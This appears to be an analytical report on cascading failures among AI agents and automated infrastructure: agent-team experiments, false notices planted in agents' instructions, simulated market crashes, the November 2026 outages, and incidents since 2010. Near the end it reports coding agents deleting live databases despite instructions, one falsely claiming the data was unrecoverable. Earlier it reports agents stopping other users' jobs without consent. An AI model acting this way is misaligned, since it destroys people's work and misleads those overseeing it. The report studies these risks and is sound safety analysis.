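In larger groups, many agents did nothing. As the number of agents rose from 4 to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent for one GPT model and from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5. But some agents also overstepped. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

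Messages often arrived too late to matter. In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medicine. The request was sent to the agent that made the final booking in at least 94 percent of runs, but that agent had seen it before booking in only 47 to 67 percent. A simple software check solved much of the problem by blocking the booking until the agent had read its messages, which works whether or not the agent is careful. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with the check, 73 percent honoured the request, compared with 46 percent when they reran them unchanged.

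Teams don't always do worse than single agents. At the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book a same-day visit, to use information that arrived through relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 percent. A single agent without those instructions had achieved 84 percent.

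Using a single agent for everyone also means that its mistakes affect everyone. The experiments measured how well it coordinates, but didn't test what happens when it breaks down. Electricity grids already have a central operator that balances supply and demand. These results are a good reason to keep that role when companies add their own agents, but a weaker reason to give it to an AI.

### Following one planted error

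*From Spark to Fire* reports a test of how a false statement spreads through teams of AI agents built with six popular frameworks. The researchers gave the first agent an outdated notice that a data source had moved, placing it in the agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even though some teams included agents whose job was to review the work.

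How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error that began with the manager reached all the agents, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10 to 16 percent of them. Delay also made the error harder to remove. A correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, compared with nearly four rounds for a correction at the sixth.

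Errors spread less easily when they arrived as ordinary messages. In a separate test with plainly worded false claims, the share of runs with a wrong final result was usually 12 percent or less, although one framework reached 47 percent on one kind of task. This is probably because agents treat their standing instructions as authoritative and messages as open to question. In a control room, an out-of-date operating manual might therefore be more dangerous than a wrong remark from another agent.

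Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of introducing a false fact to groups of agents. When the false fact was in material that all the agents read, the groups' accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy before the error was introduced, but it lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared material.

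The two studies are reasonably consistent. A group can often tolerate one member's mistake, but it does badly when the mistake comes from its manager, its instructions or its common data. However, *From Spark to Fire* counted agents as contaminated if they only repeated or used the notice, which is a milder failure than getting the final answer wrong.

### When everyone acts on the same good news

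Groups can also fail when their information is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A could handle six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and the agents received a true report that it was working again.

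Four of the five models then sent nearly every job to A. Six jobs finished, three failed, and B did nothing. The agents couldn't see one another's choices. They independently drew the same conclusion from the same information, although any one of them would have done better by picking B.

The shared report of good news still helped in some cases. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol finished about two jobs in the last round without it and six with it. But the agents responded to the report by moving together instead of spreading out between the servers. In another run, where both servers worked and the agents could see recent traffic, they oscillated between the two in a way a grid operator would recognise. All 16 agents went to A, the ten that A rejected all went to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A.

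Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average number of jobs finished from 6 to 7.25 in Sol's groups and from about 5 to 7.25 in Gemini's. Giving every agent the same number made Sol's groups do worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers, but it did nearly as well as possible when given a rule for using them. Adding one more round before the deadline also helped. The two models in that test lost no jobs, even though they still crowded onto A.

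Random delays also work for electrical equipment. British rules make home car chargers wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, so that thousands of them don't switch on together when the price falls. This kind of cascade may therefore be among the easiest to prevent, provided that someone plans for it before the agents go into service.

### Simulated markets

Finance has the most developed simulations of many AI agents acting together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes a simulated market in which the price followed the true value more closely the more AI traders there were. The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The similarity between the models, which had helped make prices accurate, now made them less accurate. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the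 average pricing error rose to between five and seven times what it was with traders who bought and sold at random.

Wang and Saxena measured how three models respond to a single fake headline, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that decide in the same way. All three models sold everything they held, and with 400 agents the market crashed in every run. A fake headline is an attack, but an old story republished by mistake could presumably have the same effect. They also tested a case with no attacker, in which 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

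The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs. Automatic halts and firm loss limits did prevent both effects, as long as they worked outside the model and didn't wait for it to respond. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none described a halt of that kind.

It is unclear how closely real markets would follow these simulations. The agents in the headline test each sold their whole holding in one order, at almost the same moment, which is close to a worst case. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that AI agents in Federal Reserve experiments followed the crowd less than human subjects did. The survey found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends treating market simulations as a source of hypotheses,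 which seems about right.

### From office tasks to a power grid

Experiments on electricity have mostly tested whether AI can do a job at all. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults and tries repairs in a simulator, with 39 failures on test networks of 14, 30 and 57 junctions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that help the French grid company RTE run engineering studies. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents its team of agents for correcting grid problems as an exploration, not a finished product. No published experiment appears to have put agents with different owners on one simulated grid to see whether an error spreads between them.

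Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, approach the question by constructing scenarios. Their smart-grid case has four patterns: trading agents that follow one another and make prices swing, agents that keep prices high without any agreement, chaotic behaviour when different kinds of agent interact, and agents that develop their own ways of communicating. This is careful reasoning about what could happen, but it measures nothing. An experiment on the first pattern might go like this:

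1. Simulate a grid with realistic power flows, reserves and protective relays, and with staff who take several minutes to respond.
2. Let AI agents control 1 percent of demand, then 10 percent, then 30 percent. Run them all on one model first, and then on several.
3. Give them a false temperature reading or a late price, and measure how many megawatts they move in each five-minute period.
4. Repeat the test with ordinary software in place of the AI, and compare how often demand moves further than the reserves can cover.

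Physical systems have protections that office tasks lack. If an agent overloads a power line, a relay disconnects the line independently of the agent. Reserves cover a sudden shortage, and a heavy spinning generator resists a sudden change in frequency. In the experiments, nothing comparable stopped an agent from making a bad booking until the researchers added a check. Laboratory failure rates could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to a grid. They could also understate it. Relays can spread a failure when many of them act at once, and rival companies may never agree on a safety lead like the one that helped so much in the experiments.

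The slowness of language models also limits the danger. A model that needs 20 seconds to answer can't interfere with a relay that acts in a tenth of a second. It could still cause harm through slower decisions, such as which power stations to run tomorrow, when to charge 50,000 cars, or which line to take out of service for repairs. If people are still checking these decisions, they usually have minutes or hours to catch a mistake.

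Many of the models that run equipment today aren't language models. Two demand forecasters trained on different cities' meter readings may share fewer errors than two chatbots trained on much the same internet text, or they may share more because both rely on the same weather service. Utilities could measure how often their own forecasters make the same errors by comparing past errors hour by hour, and most already have the records to do so.

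## The outages of November 2026

Nobody has yet run an experiment in which an error spreads between different owners' AI agents on a power grid, so the best evidence about spreading failures comes from real outages. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages in the United States disrupted Microsoft's email service, air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes how quickly people online blamed AI agents.

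The table draws on Walker, Ryan's account of the air traffic failure, and Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026). The times for the Microsoft outage come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's final report.

| Service | Date | Duration | Scale | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, mainly email | 12–13 November | 23 hours 50 minutes | Worldwide; no official count of users | Hidden software defect that appeared under load |
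| Air traffic network | 13 November | 4 hours 21 minutes | All ordinary departures in the country | Overload of old network equipment |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Not given | Some customers; late transactions with other banks | Internal software bug |
| United Airlines | 16 November | 30 minutes | Fewer than 150 flights | "Technology problem" in apps for pilots |
| NSANet, for classified information | 17 November | Not given | Not given | Unspecified technical problem |

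Apple also reported problems that Tuesday. Officials and companies ruled out cyberattacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" that the events were connected, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026).

### How Microsoft's email failed

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, receives its traffic through gateway servers, which pass each request on to the right mailbox. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, traces the outage to a Windows defect that existed only in the configuration these gateways used. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026), which is based on the company's preliminary report, supplies more of the sequence:

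1. In July, Microsoft began installing a fix to its gateway software. The fix contained a defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load, and nobody noticed it for more than three months.
2. By 12 November, nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service.
3. At 01:07 UTC that day, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, moved from an alternate gateway to the one that handled email.
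4. About 15 hours later, at the North American peak, servers began to freeze.
5. An automatic system redirected the frozen servers' traffic to the healthy ones. This raised their load, so more of them froze. At the worst point, more than four-fifths of the servers weren't responding.

The preliminary report attributes the second step to a separate issue from the day before, which Deutscher describes as another bug, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The difference matters a little because a company can postpone planned maintenance.

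Microsoft considers the lost capacity, the extra Teams traffic and the daily peak normal, even in combination, but a hidden defect could make them dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 servers share 6,500 requests a second. Each server should be able to handle 100 requests a second, but the defect makes it freeze above 85.

| Situation | Requests per second | Working servers | Load on each |
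|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 6,500 | 100 | 65 |
| 14 servers out of service | 6,500 | 86 | 76 |
| Teams traffic arrives | 6,850 | 86 | 80 |
| Daily peak | 7,350 | 86 | 85.5 |
| Most servers have frozen | 7,350 | 20 | 368 |

Any two of the three conditions would leave the load below 85, but all three together push it just above. When the first server freezes, the load on each of the others rises to 86.5, and each further freeze makes the next one more likely. Without the defect, the servers would have handled the same peak with capacity to spare.

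Two of the steps, moving traffic between gateways and redirecting it away from broken servers, are sensible responses to a small fault and normally keep a service running. They fit Perrow's warning about safety devices well, since the redirection turned a fault in some servers into a failure of most of them. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) also lists a failed containment system as a cause.

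Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they didn't reproduce the conditions of the live service. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna attributed the freezing to "lock contention" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). A lock lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data, and contention occurs when many tasks are waiting for the lock. The problem was worse on newer servers with more processor cores, probably because more tasks were competing for the same lock.

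The three months without a shared failure were also weak evidence that the fix was safe, because they showed only that such failures happen less often than about once a month.

### Why recovery took a day

Restarting a server doesn't help much if all the waiting traffic immediately returns to it. In the example, suppose 80 servers are down and engineers restart ten. The 30 working servers would each receive 245 requests a second and freeze again. At Microsoft, some servers similarly failed a second time as traffic came back. EconoTimes reports that the automatic recovery system couldn't cope with so many frozen servers, and that the usual tools couldn't quickly undo the July change. Microsoft reverted the faulty part of the code and brought the service back in stages.

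A second gateway system limited the damage. Teams and the file services OneDrive and SharePoint could move some of their traffic to it, but Exchange Online couldn't move as much. A backup that can carry only the smaller services is still useful, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the main system.

Accounts of how long the outage lasted differ because service returned at different times for different people. Redmond's email came back after nearly 18 hours (*The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, 2026). *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (Slashdot, 2026) gives a duration of about 12 hours. Microsoft puts it at 23 hours 50 minutes, but did not declare the incident resolved until almost 36 hours after it began.

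The number of people affected is even less certain. Deutscher writes that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes, but Microsoft's preliminary report gave no total. The company said in 2025 that more than 430 million people used its Microsoft 365 apps, so Deutscher's figure looks like an estimate of all the service's users. People in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour.

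Most of the delayed email arrived eventually. Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours. The company found no permanently lost business messages, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days bounced.

The outage also weakened defences against attack. Slashdot reports delays in a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery, and says some users who opened protected links may have seen an option to skip the safety check. An accidental failure can therefore make a deliberate attack easier.

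Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began. The company has promised better automatic notices by the end of 2026. Its other planned repairs run into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date.

### The nationwide ground stop

On Friday 13 November, the FAA stopped ordinary departures across the country at about 3:54 p.m. Eastern time, after controllers received inconsistent radar data and had trouble communicating with aircraft. It lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) describes the order as the second nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The previous one was in January 2023, when a system that sends notices to pilots failed.

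More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time. Ryan reports that the FAA never completely lost radar or communications and exempted medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement. Recently installed digital equipment kept working while older analogue equipment had problems. Keeping aircraft on the ground is also a fairly safe response to bad data.

Officials and reporters described the cause in several ways. Ryan mentions overloaded switches and routers, and Walker describes a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. Deutscher says the fault was in a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The Washington Post reports that officials blamed the replacement of old copper wire. All of these could be true if work on the wiring sent excess traffic through the router, but that is a guess. The investigation was still open when flights resumed.

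The counts of disrupted flights also differ, partly because they measure different things:

| What the figure counts | Number | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Flights diverted by 7:05 p.m. on Friday | At least 827 | Ryan |
| Flights cancelled because of the outage | More than 12,000 | Deutscher |
| Flights cancelled from Friday to Sunday | More than 18,000 | The Washington Post |

Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*, adds that the stop delayed more than 10,000 flights on Friday. Airlines were still cancelling flights two days after the network recovered because they had to reposition aircraft and crews. The time needed to repair a fault can therefore be a poor guide to how long its effects last.

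### A record week with fewer major outages

Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November. Walker reports that this was the highest weekly total in a year. But there had been only three major outages over the past 30 days, compared with a typical five.

These figures are compatible because the first counts complaints and the second counts outages. A single failure at a service with hundreds of millions of users can set a record for complaints. Downdetector also can't measure failures that the public doesn't experience, such as the one at the NSA.

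Clusters are also more common than most people expect. If major outages happen independently at an average rate of five per 30 days, about six weeks a year will have three or more. Walker quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier on people's tendency to mistake coincidences for conspiracies. Walker also quotes Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, who thought the incidents had very little in common.

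The 30-day count is some evidence against a sudden rise in major outages. At the usual rate, about a quarter of months would have three or fewer. If the rate had doubled to ten, only about 1 percent would. The count doesn't rule out a smaller rise, or one that began early enough to be included in what Downdetector now considers typical.

### AI and the rush to patch software

Officials favoured an explanation in which AI played an indirect part. AI models have found thousands of security flaws in recent months, and companies are hurrying to install the patches that fix them. Security specialists called the previous month "Black October" because of the number of serious flaws researchers disclosed, many of them found with AI tools. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outages happened because companies were patching on a "much larger scale" than before. Senator Mark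 Warner made a similar point but said the incidents still needed investigation.

The mechanism is plausible because every change to a complicated system carries some risk. If a company makes 1,000 changes a month and one change in 10,000 causes a major outage, it can expect an outage about every ten months. If extra patching triples the number of changes, it can expect one about every three months. If hurried reviewers also let through twice as many dangerous mistakes per change, the two effects multiply, and it can expect one about every seven weeks.

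Walker writes that most of the outages have been attributed to patching, but the published causes support this less well than the officials' statements suggest:

- Microsoft's defect did arrive in a fix, but the company began installing that fix in July, long before Black October. EconoTimes describes it as a fix to gateway software and doesn't connect it with a security flaw or with AI.
- The FAA was replacing wires, which is a change to infrastructure but not a software patch.
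- Chase and United gave too little detail for anyone outside to tell.

Clayton may have had information that the companies hadn't published. Without it, faster patching is a good reason to expect more outages in general, but an unconfirmed explanation for these ones. Leaving the flaws unpatched would also be dangerous, since attackers can use AI to find them too. A few extra hours of downtime may be worth accepting to fix a flaw that would have let someone shut down the same service on purpose.

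### What staged release can prevent

The usual protection against a bad update is staged release, in which a company installs the update on a few machines, watches them, and then gradually installs it on the rest. Suppose an update goes to 1 percent of a company's servers on Monday, 10 percent on Tuesday and all of them on Thursday. If it crashes machines immediately, the company loses 1 percent of its servers and can stop the release.

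Even a staged release spread over three months might not have revealed the Microsoft defect, because it did no visible harm until the servers were under unusual load. A better test would have been to deliberately take some capacity out of service on the newer type of server and then send in peak traffic. Staged release also works best when engineers can quickly undo a change, which Microsoft couldn't do.

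Keeping some servers on the old version for longer would make it less likely that one fault disables them all, but this would help only if the system can turn traffic away. In the earlier example, suppose half of the 86 available servers still had the June software and could each handle 100 requests a second. If the other 43 froze, the old ones could answer 4,300 of the 7,350 requests arriving each second, or nearly 60 percent. If the system sent them all 7,350, each would receive 171 a second and might fail from overload, continuing the cascade.

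Urgent security patches make staging harder, because a company that takes two weeks to finish installing one leaves many of its machines open to attack in the meantime. Prince Kohli, a software executive whom Deutscher quotes, says companies often deploy fixes without fully understanding the effects on connected systems. One compromise is to compress the stages into hours for dangerous flaws and keep the slower schedule for everything else, including routine changes that could wait until after a daily peak.

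### Whether AI had a more direct part

Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, gave conflicting accounts. On the Friday, he said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference in the ground stop. On the Monday, he told Fox News that cybersecurity officials considered the various events unrelated, but added that an unnamed technology official believed "it's the SI." (SI, for "super intelligence," is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Walker reports that Mullin suggested AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. Mullin gave no evidence for the official's belief.

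Marcus also suspected AI-written code, and he may be partly right. Walker notes that AI has greatly sped up software writing, which leaves reviewers with more code to check. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, said organisations were cutting out cross-checks, tests and safeguards to go faster. This would raise the risk whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

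Fong-Jones rejected the idea, saying that the outages were cascading failures of a kind engineers have seen for decades and had nothing to do with writing or shipping code with AI. This is a convincing account of how Microsoft's servers failed, but a less convincing one of where the July defect came from, because how a fault spreads doesn't show who wrote it. The company's records of the change could settle that by showing whether an AI tool wrote the code, who reviewed it, and how much time the reviewer had.

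The Washington Post found no indication that AI was involved in any of the incidents. The FAA ruled out its SMART planning system as a cause of the ground stop. An automatic system redirected Microsoft's traffic, but the published accounts do not identify it as AI. A simple rule, such as "send requests to servers that respond," would be enough to produce the same cascade.

The week's outages therefore support the argument's fourth premise, that failures can spread through tightly coupled systems. They involved ordinary software, so they provide no example of the second premise, in which AI controls the infrastructure that fails. An AI traffic manager might have detected that redirecting requests was making matters worse and started rejecting some, or it might have kept redirecting them, as the existing system did. The outage didn't involve an AI traffic manager, so it isn't evidence of which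 is more likely.

The week's events are mildly reassuring about the last premise, that people couldn't recover in time. Microsoft's automatic recovery failed, but its engineers understood the gateway well enough to find the defect, remove it and restore email within a day. They also had electricity, working computers and other ways to communicate, which they might not have in a wider failure.

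## Incident reports in which automated systems spread a failure

Microsoft's servers failed one after another because an automatic system, which apparently used no AI, kept redirecting traffic. In other incidents since 2010, AI's role ranged from none to taking the harmful action. The best evidence comes from detailed reports by regulators and by the companies that ran the systems, although companies have reasons to play down their own failures.

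### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) calls this the largest one-day drop on record at the time.

On May 6, 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts whose price follows an index of large American companies. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the official report's summary, values the sale at $4.1 billion. The program sold 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Buyers were already scarce that day because of bad economic news from Europe.

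1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts.
2. They soon held more than they wanted and began selling to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.
3. All this trading raised the volume, so the original program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, 9 percent of it rises from 900 to 4,500.
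4. Other traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. As Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, explains, this carried the disruption to other markets within minutes.

The program used high volume as a sign that many people wanted to buy, but mostly the same contracts were being traded back and forth. Simple rules that reacted to one another were enough to cause this without AI.

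### Whether trading halts work

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The original program kept selling for about six more minutes as they rose, so the pause probably did more to stop the fall than the end of the sale did.

Individual shares had no comparable pause across all the exchanges, and some briefly traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. From June 2010, American exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. A version introduced in 2013 also blocks trades too far from the recent average price.

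Trading halts have had mixed results since then. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 funds and shares. While some shares were halted, traders had trouble valuing the funds that held them, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. China introduced a market-wide halt rule in January 2016 and suspended the rule within a week. On the rule's last day, trading closed less than half an hour after it opened, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

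The US market-wide circuit breaker worked more smoothly in March 2020, when it halted trading for 15 minutes on each of four days. Shares kept falling for some days because investors had real reasons to sell. The flash crash did not recur, but nobody can tell how those days would have gone without the halts.

A pause therefore seems useful against programs that react to one another, if it starts in time. It never started in Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crashes. Stopping for five minutes is also safer for a market than for a power grid.

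### One faulty file on eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024), it sent out a file that described new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for. The file's rules used 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

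Earlier files had worked because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked new files also expected 21 pieces of data and approved the file. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers began to crash and restart repeatedly.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed again before they could receive the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of computers, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

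The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, in which each computer received the faulty update directly and none passed the fault to another. Releasing the update to 1 percent of those computers first would probably have crashed about 80,000 instead of 8 million. CrowdStrike's software uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the part that failed applied fixed rules.

### Two automated processes in conflict at Amazon

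Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how an outage at AWS's Northern Virginia data centres on 19 and 20 October 2025 disrupted Slack, Snapchat and many other services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. A program called the Planner writes updated lists of the servers at that address, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, install them.

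1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the installed one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor installed a much newer list.
3. The slow Enactor finally installed its old list over the new one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The faster Enactor was deleting obsolete lists. It deleted the old one, although that list was now in use.

DynamoDB's address no longer pointed to any server, and the automation couldn't repair it. Amazon ran three Enactors so that updates would continue if one failed, but running more than one made the conflict possible.

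Engineers restored the address in less than three hours. The outage lasted almost 12 hours longer because other systems had fallen behind. One of them had to renew its connection with every server before it could start new work on that server. With so many servers, renewals expired before the system could finish them and then rejoined the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually cleared the backlog by limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

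Another automatic system then tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. It wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, until engineers switched off the automatic removal. Some legitimate customers couldn't report problems because the support site locked them out. The site would have bypassed its account database if the database had not responded, but the database returned incorrect responses.

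Separation between systems and regions limited the damage. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. Afterwards, Amazon switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

AI can also link services without making any decisions, because the data centres it runs in draw so much power. On 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in Virginia. Equipment on the line repeatedly tried to reconnect it in case the fault was temporary, and each attempt made the voltage dip again. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, counts six dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the grid's protective equipment handled every one correctly.

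Many data centres in the area were set to switch to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid at once and stayed off for hours, out of a total loss of about 1,500 megawatts. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal and operators had to disconnect equipment to bring it down, but customers kept their power.

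A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a failed line led data centres to cut their demand by 2,970 megawatts. This pushed the voltage up, which led data centres to cut another 1,099 megawatts. In terms of the branching model, each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of 0.37 megawatts in the next, so the cascade died out. This ratio comes from a single event and could be higher in an area with more data centres or fewer generators. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that the standard allows.

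PJM's net loss of about 3,800 megawatts was more than twice as large as in 2024. Not all of the computers were running AI, but AI accounts for much of the growth in data centres. AI workloads also make power demand swing sharply, which wears out batteries and backup generators, according to the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. If that wear is common, data centres' backup power may be less reliable in a long outage.

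The problem closely resembles that of the German solar installations that would all have disconnected at 50.2 hertz. It has a similar remedy, which is to require equipment to tolerate short disturbances. Six days before the 2026 event, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year. PJM does not expect the requirements on tolerating disturbances until 2027.

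### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

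This can happen suddenly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a blackout raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. Asking for confirmation, as Bianchi and colleagues proposed, works when requests arrive at different times, but in a blackout every car needs confirmation at once.

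Waymo blames the dark signals for most of the congestion. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) report in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles. The company paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo has since given the cars more information about power cuts so they can cross intersections with less human help. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks.

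### A hundred taxis stop in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the technology company Baidu began stopping on the roads of Wuhan, China, because of a failure in their own system. At least 100 stopped, according to a traffic officer cited by The Express Tribune (2026). Caixin Global (2026) puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000, so perhaps a tenth of it was affected. Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

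Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos in which other vehicles had hit some of the taxis from behind. Stopping is usually the safest thing for a self-driving car to do when its software can't determine how to proceed, but it is much less safe in a fast lane at night, and a hundred stopped cars can block the roads that rescuers need.

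The police blamed the Baidu outage on a "system failure." Four weeks later, Baidu had not commented on the cause, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). AI was driving the cars, but the fault could have been in the driving model, a server or the network between them. Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which limited the industry's growth.

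### Agents that delete live data

In some incidents, an AI agent chose the harmful action. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

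In April 2026, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and backups of the rental-software company PocketOS, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours, and car-rental firms and other customers lost bookings and records. Backups give little protection if the agent can delete them too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss of a finished television season, whose backup also failed.

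In the best-known case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that The Decoder summarises. Amazon disputes this account and blamed "user error," saying that somebody had set up access permissions wrongly. It said that the interruption affected one cost-tracking tool in one region, that no customer had asked about it, and that a claim of another incident at AWS was "entirely false."

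Both accounts could be largely right. Bad permissions explain why an agent was able to delete the system but not why it did so, and Amazon's statement doesn't mention Kiro's decision to delete it. The company now requires another person to review access to live systems, which would protect against mistakes by both engineers and agents.

Amazon's shopping site then had four severe incidents in one week of March 2026. One outage stopped customers from checking out for six hours, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" involving changes made with AI. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, traces the advice to an agent that relied on an outdated internal wiki. The engineer's mistake closely resembles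 that of the hypothetical grid operator in *SoK* who accepts a recommendation based on bad documents, though here the result was lost sales. Amazon responded with 90 days of extra checks on changes to about 335 important systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

### How much AI decided

| Incident | Trigger | Path of spread | Role of AI | Duration | Harm | What stopped it |
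|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Large automated sale | Trading programs reacted to one another | None needed | About 30 minutes | Wild prices; cancelled trades | Automatic pause, then buyers |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty file | Same file on every computer | None in the part that failed | 10 days for 99% repair | 8 million computers crashed | Withdrawal and manual repair |
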